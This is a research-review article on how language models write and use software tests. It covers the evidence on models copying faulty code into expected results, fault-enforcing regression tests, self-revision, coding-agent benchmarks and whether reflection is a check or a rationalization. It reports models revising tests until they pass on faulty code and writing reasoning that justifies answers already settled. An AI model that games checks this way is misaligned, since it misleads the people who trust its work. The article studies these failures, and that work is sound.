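An expected result can be a property of the output rather than an exact value. For a sorting program, a test can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) separates the form of such a check from the evidence for it. If a specification for sorting people by age doesn't say how to order two people of the same age, a test that requires one order will wrongly fail a program that uses the other.

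### One misreading, two mistakes

Suppose a specification asks for a function that counts the abundant numbers that do not exceed n. A model reads this as the abundant numbers *below* n and writes:

`def count_abundant(n): return sum(is_abundant(k) for k in range(1, n))`

Say a model writes a Python function to count the abundant numbers up to and including n, but loops over `range(1, n)`. That range stops at n − 1, so the function never checks n itself. The model then writes a test for n = 20. It counts only the abundant numbers below 20, which are 12 and 18, and gives 2 as the expected result. The function also returns 2, so the test passes, but the right answer is 3 because 20 is abundant too.

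The input n = 20 was a good choice because the two readings give different results for it. For n = 25 both give 4, so that case could not have revealed the mistake. The test's only error is its expected result, which lets the faulty function pass and would make a correct one fail.

The model could also have read the specification correctly when writing the test but copied the expected result, 2, from the code by running or tracing it. Hiding the code from the tester prevents this copying but doesn't stop a model from misreading the specification twice. In both cases, the wrong program passes about as easily as a right one would, so a pass gives very little evidence that the code is correct, as the calculation for shared mistakes showed.

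Copying the program's output can also produce a bad test when the program is correct. A test could record that the function returns 0 for n = −5, but the specification may not cover negative numbers, and another correct program might raise an error. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes this as an oracle that is consistent with the code but invalid.

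### Judging an expected result beside faulty code

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined whether models judge an expected result by what the code does or by what it should do. They used tests for 24 Java projects. Each test ends in an *assertion*, the line that compares the program's result with the expected one. They paired correct and wrong assertions with the original code and with versions containing a small inserted fault, which gave four combinations. The model had to say in one word whether the assertion was correct.

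The most revealing case is a correct assertion paired with faulty code, because the assertion states what the program should do and so contradicts what it actually does. The table gives the results when the models saw the whole class (the unit of Java code that contains the function) and its documentation.

| Model | Correct assertions accepted: correct code | Correct assertions accepted: faulty code | Wrong assertions rejected: correct code | Wrong assertions rejected: faulty code |
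|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | not reported | not reported |

Every model accepted a smaller share of correct assertions when the code was faulty, with drops of 7 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5-mini, the newest model and the only one trained to reason at length, accepted the most correct assertions when the code was correct but also had the largest drop.

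Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the models follow the code. The last two columns leave some doubt, because the models also rejected more *wrong* assertions when the code was faulty. For GPT-3.5-turbo and Codestral, that increase was larger than the drop on correct assertions. Perhaps odd-looking code makes a model more inclined to reject any assertion. A more direct test would use wrong assertions that match the faulty code's behavior, but the wrong assertions in this experiment only had to fail on the correct code.

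Other results suggest that models follow the code. One model rejected a correct expected value because it had concluded from the faulty code that the function should return −2. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs made little difference. Names in the test gave the models another clue to the intended behavior. GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 62.5% of assertions in tests written by human developers, but only 47.1% when the researchers replaced informative names, such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, with generic ones like `test0`.

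### Writing tests beside faulty code

Usually a model has to write the expected result rather than judge someone else's. Huang and colleagues varied the information given to the model for this task. In one experiment, a version of GPT-3.5-turbo wrote tests for 125 C++ tasks and 100 Java tasks. A task counted as right only if all its tests agreed with a correct program.

| What the model saw | C++ tasks right | Java tasks right |
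|---|---|---|
| Task and correct code | 33.6% | 81.0% |
| Task alone | 29.6% | 76.0% |
| Task and incorrect code | 23.2% | 71.0% |

Someone testing a program doesn't know whether its code is correct, so the useful comparison is with showing the model only the task. Compared with that, correct code added 4 or 5 points and incorrect code took away 5 or 6. In Python, incorrect code hurt much more than correct code helped. Across 11 models and three sets of tasks, 72% of individual tests were right when the models saw only the task. Correct code raised this to 74%, and incorrect code lowered it to 47%.

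Showing models the code had a smaller effect on finding bugs, because one correct test on an input that triggers a fault is enough to expose it. Tests written from the task alone exposed 69% of the incorrect Python programs, and tests from models that were shown the incorrect program exposed 63%. For these fairly easy faults, the main drawback of showing the code was that models wrote more wrong tests.

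Huang and colleagues also found that models are misled less by their own code than by code from elsewhere. The gap in test accuracy between correct and incorrect code was 8.5 points when the model had written the code and 17.1 points when it had not. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison measures how much the code shown to a model affects its tests. A model that has misread the task may write the same wrong test without seeing any code.

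A follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), used harder faults and imitated the way people work with coding assistants. It collected incorrect Python programs that failed at least one of the reference tests for their task but no more than half. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote tests under two conditions. In one, the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own answer, and the user asked for tests. In the other, the model started a new conversation and saw only the task. A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models found about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was presented as their own answer and 25% when they saw only the task.

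Showing models the task description along with the code helped little. In a related comparison, models that saw both found only 1.9 points more faults than models that saw the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Asking models to reason step by step, or to question and correct their own tests, did not make up for showing them the code. With either method, models that saw the code found about 13 points fewer faults than models given a plain request based on the task alone.

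Even in the better condition, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Some tests may have repeated the misreading that caused the fault, and others may have used inputs that did not reveal it. Stronger models might find more faults, but among 2024 models, Huang and colleagues saw no strong link between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it.

### Reaching a fault without reporting it

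A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It *detects* the fault only if its expected result also shows that this behavior is wrong. In the abundant-number example, the test with n = 20 triggers the fault but does not detect it.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests triggered faults and how often they detected them. They gathered 6,066 faults from programs by five models, keeping the hardest fault for each task, and drew test suites from a pool of mostly model-written tests. The suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%, because the tests accepted nearly all of the wrong results. When the researchers hid the program and had models write the expected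 results from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

In the study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, tests generated from the task alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Seeing the code may help a model choose an input that triggers a fault but also lead it to expect the wrong result.

### When the model doesn't copy the code

Models sometimes base the expected result on what they memorized in training instead of the code they are given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to public programs and asked eight models to write tests for the altered versions, without describing what the programs should do. One program counted the distinct strings in its input, and the altered version skipped the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings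 and gave 10 as the expected result, although the altered program prints 9.

Of 119,163 tests for altered programs, 23,977 failed, and more than 99% of those passed on the original programs. Haroon and colleagues treat this as a weakness because they regard each change as a new requirement that the tests should reflect. But if the change had been a bug, the same tests would have caught it. The programs came from a large public collection, so the models may have seen them in training. Memory is less likely to help with a newly specified function.

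Models can also infer the intended behavior of unfamiliar code. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 recent bugs from real Java projects, each with a test that reveals it. They deleted the assertions and asked two older models to write new ones, without mentioning a bug. When the models saw only the rest of the test, their assertions distinguished the faulty version from the corrected one 41% of the time. When they saw the whole faulty class, the rate was 54%.

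Seeing more of the faulty code seems to have helped, but much of the gain came from writing valid Java more often, with the share of tests that compiled rising from 49% to 76%. Of the tests that compiled, about 83% distinguished the two versions when the models saw no program code, compared with about 70% when they saw the class. This comparison is rough because different tests compiled in each condition, but it suggests that the code helped the models write a usable assertion and made the expected result somewhat less reliable. The researchers also supplied inputs that were certain to trigger the bug, which a model testing its own program would have to find itself.

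A smaller study, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), gave five models written requirements but no code and had them write oracles for ten real bugs. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

### Are such tests still useful?

Recording what a program does now is useful even when programmers don't know whether it is right, because a test that used to pass will fail if a later change alters the behavior by accident. This is *regression testing*, and it works even when the expected result is wrong. Suppose someone edits `is_abundant` so that it accepts perfect numbers by mistake. The count for n = 20 now includes 6 as well as 12 and 18, so the program returns 3. The test with the expected result 2 fails and exposes a real error.

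Suppose instead that someone fixes the original fault, so that the function includes n. It now counts 12, 18 and 20, and returns 3. The test fails with the same message. A regression test detects that behavior has changed, but a person still has to find out whether the change was for the worse. Someone who trusts the test may undo the fix. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend model-written tests for protecting mature code, and warn that such tests are more likely to "bake in" errors in new code.

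Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project) from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and inserted small faults into the changed code. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to expose. The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, and had it write a test covering the changed lines, with up to six turns to make the test pass. They ran each finished test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

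| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Name in the study | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fail | Pass | Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Pass | Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A fault-enforcing test wrongly passes while the program is faulty and wrongly fails once someone repairs it. In SciPy, for instance, one inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

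The model produced 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones, partly because the researchers told it to keep revising each test until it passed on the faulty code. An ordinary tool of this kind would also discard any test that still failed, including every fault-revealing test. The experiment therefore measures a common way of generating tests, and a model free to report a suspicious failure might do better. The faults were also artificial, and the researchers tried only one small model.

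Ordinary development seldom turns a fault-enforcing test into one that catches the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test forward through later versions of the projects. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still accepted their fault, and most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the relevant code. The researchers put the fault back into each later version, so these figures do not show how long real faults would last. The projects' own tests later caught the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

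### Why passing and coverage are poor measures

Toolmakers often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run. A pass is weak evidence that the program is correct if the model took the expected result from the program, and even weaker if the model revised the test until it passed, because these methods would lead to a pass whether the program was right or wrong. In the regression experiment, between 58% and 81% of the finished tests passed on code with a known fault.

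*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches at its decision points, that the tests execute. Low coverage is a warning, since a test cannot find a fault in a line it never runs. But high coverage shows only that the tests ran the code, because coverage doesn't depend on the expected results. A test of `count_abundant(20)` runs the whole function whether its expected result is 2, 3 or 500. In the experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, GPT-4.1-mini's tests covered 96.6% of lines when the model had the faulty program in its conversation and 98.1% when it saw only the task, yet the share of faults they found was 17.7 points higher in the second condition.

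*Mutation testing* is a stricter measure. It makes small changes to the program and counts how many the tests detect, so tests that run the code without checking much score poorly. But it normally treats the existing program as correct. The test with the expected result 2 would score well because it would detect a change that made `is_abundant` accept perfect numbers. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, tests chosen by this measure triggered 32.2% of the faults, no more than tests chosen by coverage.

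Inspecting the form of the tests does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from coding agents with 24,941 from human developers, without running them. It classed 85% of the agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88% of the humans'. An assertion counts as strong if it checks something specific, such as whether `count_abundant(20)` equals exactly 2. The agents' tests also covered a wider variety of edge cases, such as zeros and empty lists.

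## Does acting on its own tests improve a model's answer?

When an answer fails a test, a model usually revises the answer. The revision may repair a wrong answer, but it may also break a correct one if the test itself was wrong. For example, a model that trusts the mistaken expected result of 2 for `count_abundant(20)` would change a correct loop to leave out n. Whether testing helps overall depends on how often the model repairs wrong answers and how often it breaks correct ones.

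### The condition for a net gain

Suppose that a model's first answers are right with probability a. A share d of the wrong answers fail a test, and a share f of the right answers also fail one, which makes them false alarms. After a failure, the model repairs a wrong answer with probability r and breaks a right one with probability b. If it leaves alone every answer that passes, its accuracy after one round of revision is

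a + (1 − a)·d·r − a·f·b.

The second term is the share of answers that the model repairs, and the third is the share that it breaks. Testing therefore improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)·d·r > a·f·b.

A model that is already accurate can lose accuracy by acting on its tests, even when wrong answers fail more than twice as often as right ones and a repair is more likely than a breakage. Suppose d = 0.7, f = 0.3, r = 0.3 and b = 0.2. A model that starts at 40% accuracy repairs 12.6% of its answers and breaks 2.4%, so it gains 10.2 percentage points. A model that starts at 90% repairs 2.1% and breaks 5.4%, so it loses 3.3 points, because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break. False alarms make up 79% of its failures, compared with 22% for the weaker model. At these rates, models that start below about 78% accuracy gain and those that start above it lose.

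With these rates, repeating the process moves both models towards 78%, one from above and the other from below. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes revision by two such rates, the share of wrong answers it corrects (here d·r) and the share of right answers it spoils (here f·b), and cites work by Liu and Meng that uses them to model repeated revision. If the model never spoils a right answer, accuracy can only rise, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for this case in which accuracy approaches 100% over repeated rounds. The formula assumes that every round has the same chance of correcting an error, which is optimistic because the errors that survive several rounds are probably the hard ones.

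The rates also differ between models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its own errors without outside help, while the less accurate GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. Correcting a sixth of the remaining 6% adds one percentage point of accuracy, even if the model never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. At 95% accuracy, d·r must be more than 19 times f·b for revision to raise accuracy.

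### Trusted tests and self-generated tests

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, January 2025) compares revising a program after trusted tests with revising it after self-generated ones. Four models worked on programming problems, including the 164 short Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. For each problem, the model wrote a program and, from the task description, ten tests. If the program failed any of them, the model saw the input, the expected result and the actual result, and revised the program, up to two times. For comparison, the models also revised their programs after failing the benchmark's own, trusted tests.

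| Model | First attempt | After two rounds with trusted tests | After two rounds with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.9% | 84.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

Every model improved with trusted tests and got worse with its own. Using its own tests, GPT-4o ended up solving one fewer problem, having lost five after the first round and then recovered four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved twelve fewer. The gains from trusted tests also appeared on a version of the benchmark with 80 times as many tests, where GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 92.1%.

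About 90% of the expected results in GPT-4o's tests were correct, but only 59% of its sets of ten tests had no errors, and one wrong test is enough to trigger a revision. If the errors had been independent, only about 34% of the sets (0.898¹⁰) would have had none. The errors therefore cluster, with about two and a half wrong tests in the average faulty set. GPT-4o may have misread some tasks, which would make several expected results wrong at once, or some tasks may simply have been harder than others.

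These figures also give a rough minimum for f, the share of right programs that fail their own tests. GPT-4o's first programs were right on 151 problems and wrong on 13, while 67 of its test sets contained a wrong expected result. Even if all 13 wrong programs had faulty test sets, at least 54 right programs did too. A right program fails any test whose expected result is wrong, so f was at least 36% (54 of 151), and false alarms outnumbered real ones by at least four to one. Most of those right programs must still have worked after the first round, because otherwise GPT-4o would have lost far more than five problems in it.

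In one case, GPT-4o broke a correct program that was supposed to return a position in a list. The model's own test gave 1 as the expected output, but the task description required 4. After seeing the program fail the test, GPT-4o changed its correct reading of the task to fit the test.

When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10, its accuracy after one round of revision fell slightly, from 89.0% to 87.8%, and the share of test sets with no incorrect tests fell from 59% to 48%. Extra tests give more chances to catch a wrong program, but they also make it more likely that a correct program will be checked against an incorrect test.

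### Mixed results on harder problems

The net-gain condition suggests that self-testing should help more on harder problems, where more first answers are wrong. Chen, Tao and colleagues tested this on 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and only GPT-4o improved overall. It improved most when told only that its program had failed, with accuracy rising from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds. Most of that gain came from medium problems, where accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.0%. When it also saw the details of the failure, it reached 48.0%.

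Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score stayed at 55.8% when it learned only that a test had failed, but fell to 49.3% when it saw the details of the failure. The two smaller models got worse in both cases. A bare failure message prompts the model to recheck its answer, but if the details include a wrong expected result, the model also has an incorrect result to match.

A model with low initial accuracy improves only if it can repair its errors. With detailed feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 16.4% to 8.6% because it broke more programs than it fixed.

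Chen, Tao and colleagues report that false alarms outnumbered real ones on the easier benchmarks. They then say that LiveCodeBench showed "a different pattern", but again describe more false alarms than real ones. The sentence probably has the two terms the wrong way round, because their explanation, that a failing program is more likely to be really wrong when the problems are hard, makes sense only if real alarms were more common on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o's accuracy also supports this reading. Since 54% of its first programs were wrong, false alarms could outnumber real ones only if right programs failed its tests at a higher rate than wrong programs did.

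### Watching the program run

A model can also use information from running a program without relying on an expected result. Chen, Tao and colleagues divided each program into short blocks and recorded the values of its variables before and after each block. They gave the model this *execution trace* and the test's input, but not the expected result or whether the program had passed. The model had to decide from the trace whether the program was doing what the task required. In the abundant-number example, the trace would show the loop reaching 20 and the count going from 2 to 3, which the model could compare with the words "do not exceed n".

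Traces prevent the most direct harm from a wrong test. When it saw a trace, GPT-4o kept the correct list program that it had broken after seeing the wrong expected result. All four models improved on LiveCodeBench after two rounds, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, or two to seven problems. GPT-4o gained less from traces on that benchmark than from bare failure messages. Results on easier problems varied, with Llama-3-70B falling from 71.2% to 69.6% on one benchmark. A trace shows what the program did, but the model still has to work out what it should have done, so a model that has misread the task can misjudge a correct trace.

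### Newer models repairing faulty programs

These models are old by late-2026 standards. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that models from 2024 and 2025, even at 8 billion parameters, benefit from trying to repair their own programs without extra training. A higher r makes a net gain easier to reach, but the source of the feedback still matters because trusted tests keep f near zero and self-generated tests may not.

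*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-generated feedback more directly and on newer models. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to repair faulty model-written contest programs that passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. In every condition, the models were told that the program was wrong. On average, they repaired 47.6% of the programs with no test to guide them, and 41.6% when they first wrote a test meant to expose the fault.

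Ten of the eleven models did worse after writing a test. GPT-5.2 fell only from 65.0% to 64.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.5% to 53.5%. Every program was wrong to begin with, so the whole difference is a fall in r. Only 55% of the models' tests both exposed the fault and gave the right expected result, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the harm to tests that missed the fault. A model that misdiagnoses a program and writes a test for the wrong problem may then change code that was already correct.

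Valid tests gave the models little or no help in repairing programs. The models repaired 64.2% of programs using a test they had just written for the purpose, 57.8% using one supplied from an earlier task, and 63.9% with no test. These figures cover only programs for which the models had valid tests from both sources. However, the experiment did not measure one of the main benefits of testing, which is finding out that a program is wrong. The models already had that information for every program, whereas a model checking its own work may need a failed test to get it.

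### Coding agents that rarely write tests

A *coding agent* is a model that repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs commands until it marks the task as finished. It can run its program many times, inspect the results and change its tests. Researchers often evaluate agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the issue and a copy of the code, and the issue counts as solved if the agent's change passes hidden tests.

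*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on these issues. In 3,000 of them, six models used a simple agent program whose standard instructions recommend testing edge cases but leave the details to the model.

| Model | Issues on which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
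| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file, yet it solved more issues than three models that nearly always did. A model can therefore do well without writing test files. But we can't conclude that tests are useless, because the models differ in many other ways and a weaker model may need tests more.

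The other 2,000 runs compared each model with itself. Chen, Peng and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues on which it started or stopped writing test files as told | Solved before | Solved after | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
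| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The instructions had a clearer effect on the number of tokens (units of text) each model read. Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 33% fewer. GPT-5.2 read 9% more when told to write them.

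The confidence intervals are wide enough to include effects that would matter. Kimi K2 Thinking might lose six points without test files, which would be a large loss to accept for cheaper runs. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner may also do worse without them. On the 373 issues where it stopped writing test files, it solved 28 that it had failed before and failed 49 that it had solved. But on 54 issues where it wrote no test file in either run, it gained 11 and lost 3, so something other than test files was also changing the results.

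GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it newly solved 27 issues and no longer solved 27 others. The new condition may have helped on as many issues as it hurt, but chance could produce the same result. An agent may solve an issue on one attempt and fail on the next, and Chen, Peng and colleagues ran each condition only once per issue. Some of the original runs also used a different version of the agent program.

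### What counting test files misses

The study counted a test file only if the agent wrote a whole Python file whose name followed a common pattern, such as starting with "test". An agent can also check its work by running the project's existing tests or executing a line or two of Python from the command line. GPT-5.2 may therefore have checked its work on more than the 2.4% of issues where it wrote a test file. The models told not to write test files could still run existing tests, so the experiment compares two ways of working that both allow testing.

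Many of the files counted as tests were not tests in the strict sense. A line such as `print(count_abundant(20))` only displays the result for the agent to look at, while an assertion such as `assert count_abundant(20) == 3` checks it against an expected value. The five models that wrote enough files to analyze wrote far more lines that printed values than assertions. Across the issues it solved and wrote test files for, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 printing lines and 5 assertions per issue.

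These prints work somewhat like execution traces. They don't include an expected result that could be wrong, and the agent can use them to learn how unfamiliar code behaves before deciding what to change. The agent may still compare the printed value with a mistaken idea of what it should be. The study did not track which outputs led to which edits, so it can't separate the value of looking at results from the value of formal tests.

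### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

The hidden tests that decide whether an agent has solved an issue can also be wrong. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter out flawed problems from an earlier benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on the new benchmark in February 2026. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

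The most common flaw was a test that only passed if the solution was written in one particular way. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for behavior that isn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.

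Wrong solutions can also pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the projects' tests, not only those in the files the original fix changed, and found that 7.8% of the passing solutions from three agents were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests that rejected about 20% of the passing solutions from the top 30 agents, lowering the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

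Project maintainers are stricter still. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed solutions by five models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the hidden tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the original human solutions. Some of their objections were about style rather than correctness. They also reviewed solutions that failed the hidden tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve.

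These faults make it harder to detect any benefit from an agent's own tests. An agent that tests edge cases may fix errors that the hidden tests never check for, and those fixes won't raise its score. If a hidden test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, the agent's own tests can't help it find that name.

GPT-5.2's high score with few test files may also partly reflect memory, since a model that remembers a fix has little need to test it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems, which suggests that they had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The study of 5,000 runs cannot show how much memory contributed to the score.

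### Using a failed test to find the fault

Later work on stronger agents suggests that how an agent uses a failing test matters as much as whether it has one. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried giving an agent better tests. With GPT-5.4, the agent solved 74 of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified when it wrote its own tests to reproduce the reported bug. When specialized test generators wrote the tests instead, it solved 71, 71 and 73. These differences could be due to chance, but they show no sign of improvement.

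A test counted as correct if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix. The generators wrote correct tests for between 42 and 70 of the 100 issues. On the issues with an incorrect test, the agent solved two or three fewer than it had with its own tests. Correct tests made little difference, changing the number solved by between −1 and +2.

One reason is that a correct test may cover only part of the issue. Django, a web framework, displayed Chinese characters in some stored data as codes on both the page for editing the data and the page for reading it. The generated test checked only the editing page. The agent fixed that page and stopped when the test passed. This was a false pass for the issue as a whole, because the reading page was still broken.

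Guo and colleagues then built an agent, SWE-Doctor, that writes a separate test for each requirement in the issue and runs it in a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show the values of its variables. It uses the results to record where the fault probably lies and how it leads to the failure. The agent that writes the fix receives these notes as evidence rather than an instruction to make the tests pass, and must also check that it has dealt with every requirement.

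On 107 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, SWE-Doctor solved 59.4% on average across five models, compared with 50.5% for the simple agent it builds on. The improvement was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, from 73.7% to 75.7%. SWE-Doctor also costs more, averaging $0.64 per issue on SWE-bench Pro compared with $0.52 for the simple agent, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work.

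In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Guo and colleagues removed the debugging stage and gave the agent only the tests. The agent still solved 60.0% of the issues with correct tests, but its solve rate on issues with wrong tests fell from 53.1% to 40.6%. A test with a wrong expected result still runs the faulty code, so the debugger can show what happens there. This fits the earlier results with execution traces, though the difference is only 4 of the 32 issues with wrong tests.

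*REAgent* (2026) also reports that imperfect tests can substantially improve an agent's results. This is consistent with the net-gain condition, which allows some false alarms as long as the agent repairs more answers than it breaks. But the scores on SWE-bench Pro also call for caution. OpenAI recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken. Some of its tests reject correct solutions, and others cover so little that incomplete solutions pass.

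## Is a model checking its answer or justifying it?

A failed test gives a model a reason to change its answer. But models do much of their checking in their own text, where no program reports a failure. For example, a model that has counted three abundant numbers up to 20 may write "let me check", go through 12, 18 and 20 again, and confirm the answer. Perhaps the model kept its answer because it was right, and would have changed it if the recount had come to two. Or perhaps the model would have said three whatever the recount showed. Only in the second case is the check a *post-hoc rationalization*, reasoning written to support an answer the model had settled on other grounds.

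A real check and a rationalization can look identical. One way to tell them apart is to alter the result of the check, such as the total in a recount, and see whether the final answer changes to match. Another is to collect answers that were wrong at first and count how many the model corrects. A model's *reflection* is the reasoning it writes after first reaching a candidate answer. If reflection never corrects an error, wrong answers survive it as reliably as right ones, so surviving it is no evidence that an answer is right.

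### How often reflection changes an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted how often eight reasoning models changed their answers. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics datasets, and more than half of these were repeated attempts at the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Another model read the solutions and marked the lines that stated an answer. People checked 426 of these marks, in 100 solutions, and judged 94% correct.

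Kang and colleagues treated the text between one stated answer and the next as a single reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they made more errors on the hard ones.

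Reflection in this sense includes trying examples, but also solving the problem again by another method, redoing a calculation, and just restating the answer in the form the question requires. The count combines all of these, so it doesn't show how well trying examples works on its own.

### Why the 90% figure does not show bias

A perfect checker would also leave most answers unchanged. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right on its first answer, and states an answer four times in each solution, close to the average of 4.3 in the solutions that people checked. Three reflections follow each first answer, making 300 in total. A perfect checker would correct the 20 wrong answers at the first reflection and confirm the right answer in the other 280 reflections, so 93% of its reflections would leave the answer unchanged. For a model that never changed an answer, the figure would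 be 100%, so "over 90%" is compatible with both.

The low rate of corrections is more informative. In this example, a rate of 2% would mean that the model corrected 6 of its 20 wrong answers. The share of wrong first answers that a model corrects is a better measure than the share of reflections that change nothing. Results for one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B, allow a rough estimate of the share corrected. Kang and colleagues also ran this model with a small detector that ended the reasoning as soon as an answer appeared.

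| Problem set | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Accuracy with full reasoning | Share of errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| Average accuracy and its change | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

Continuing to reflect, rather than stopping, removed about a fifth of the errors overall. On Math500, the easiest set, it removed more than half, but accuracy rose by only three points because few answers were wrong to begin with. These figures are net of any right answers that reflection made wrong. They may be slightly too high, because the detector probably stopped some solutions too early. Stopping lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, which is more than reflection raised it for any model when Kang and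 colleagues compared first and final answers within the same solutions.

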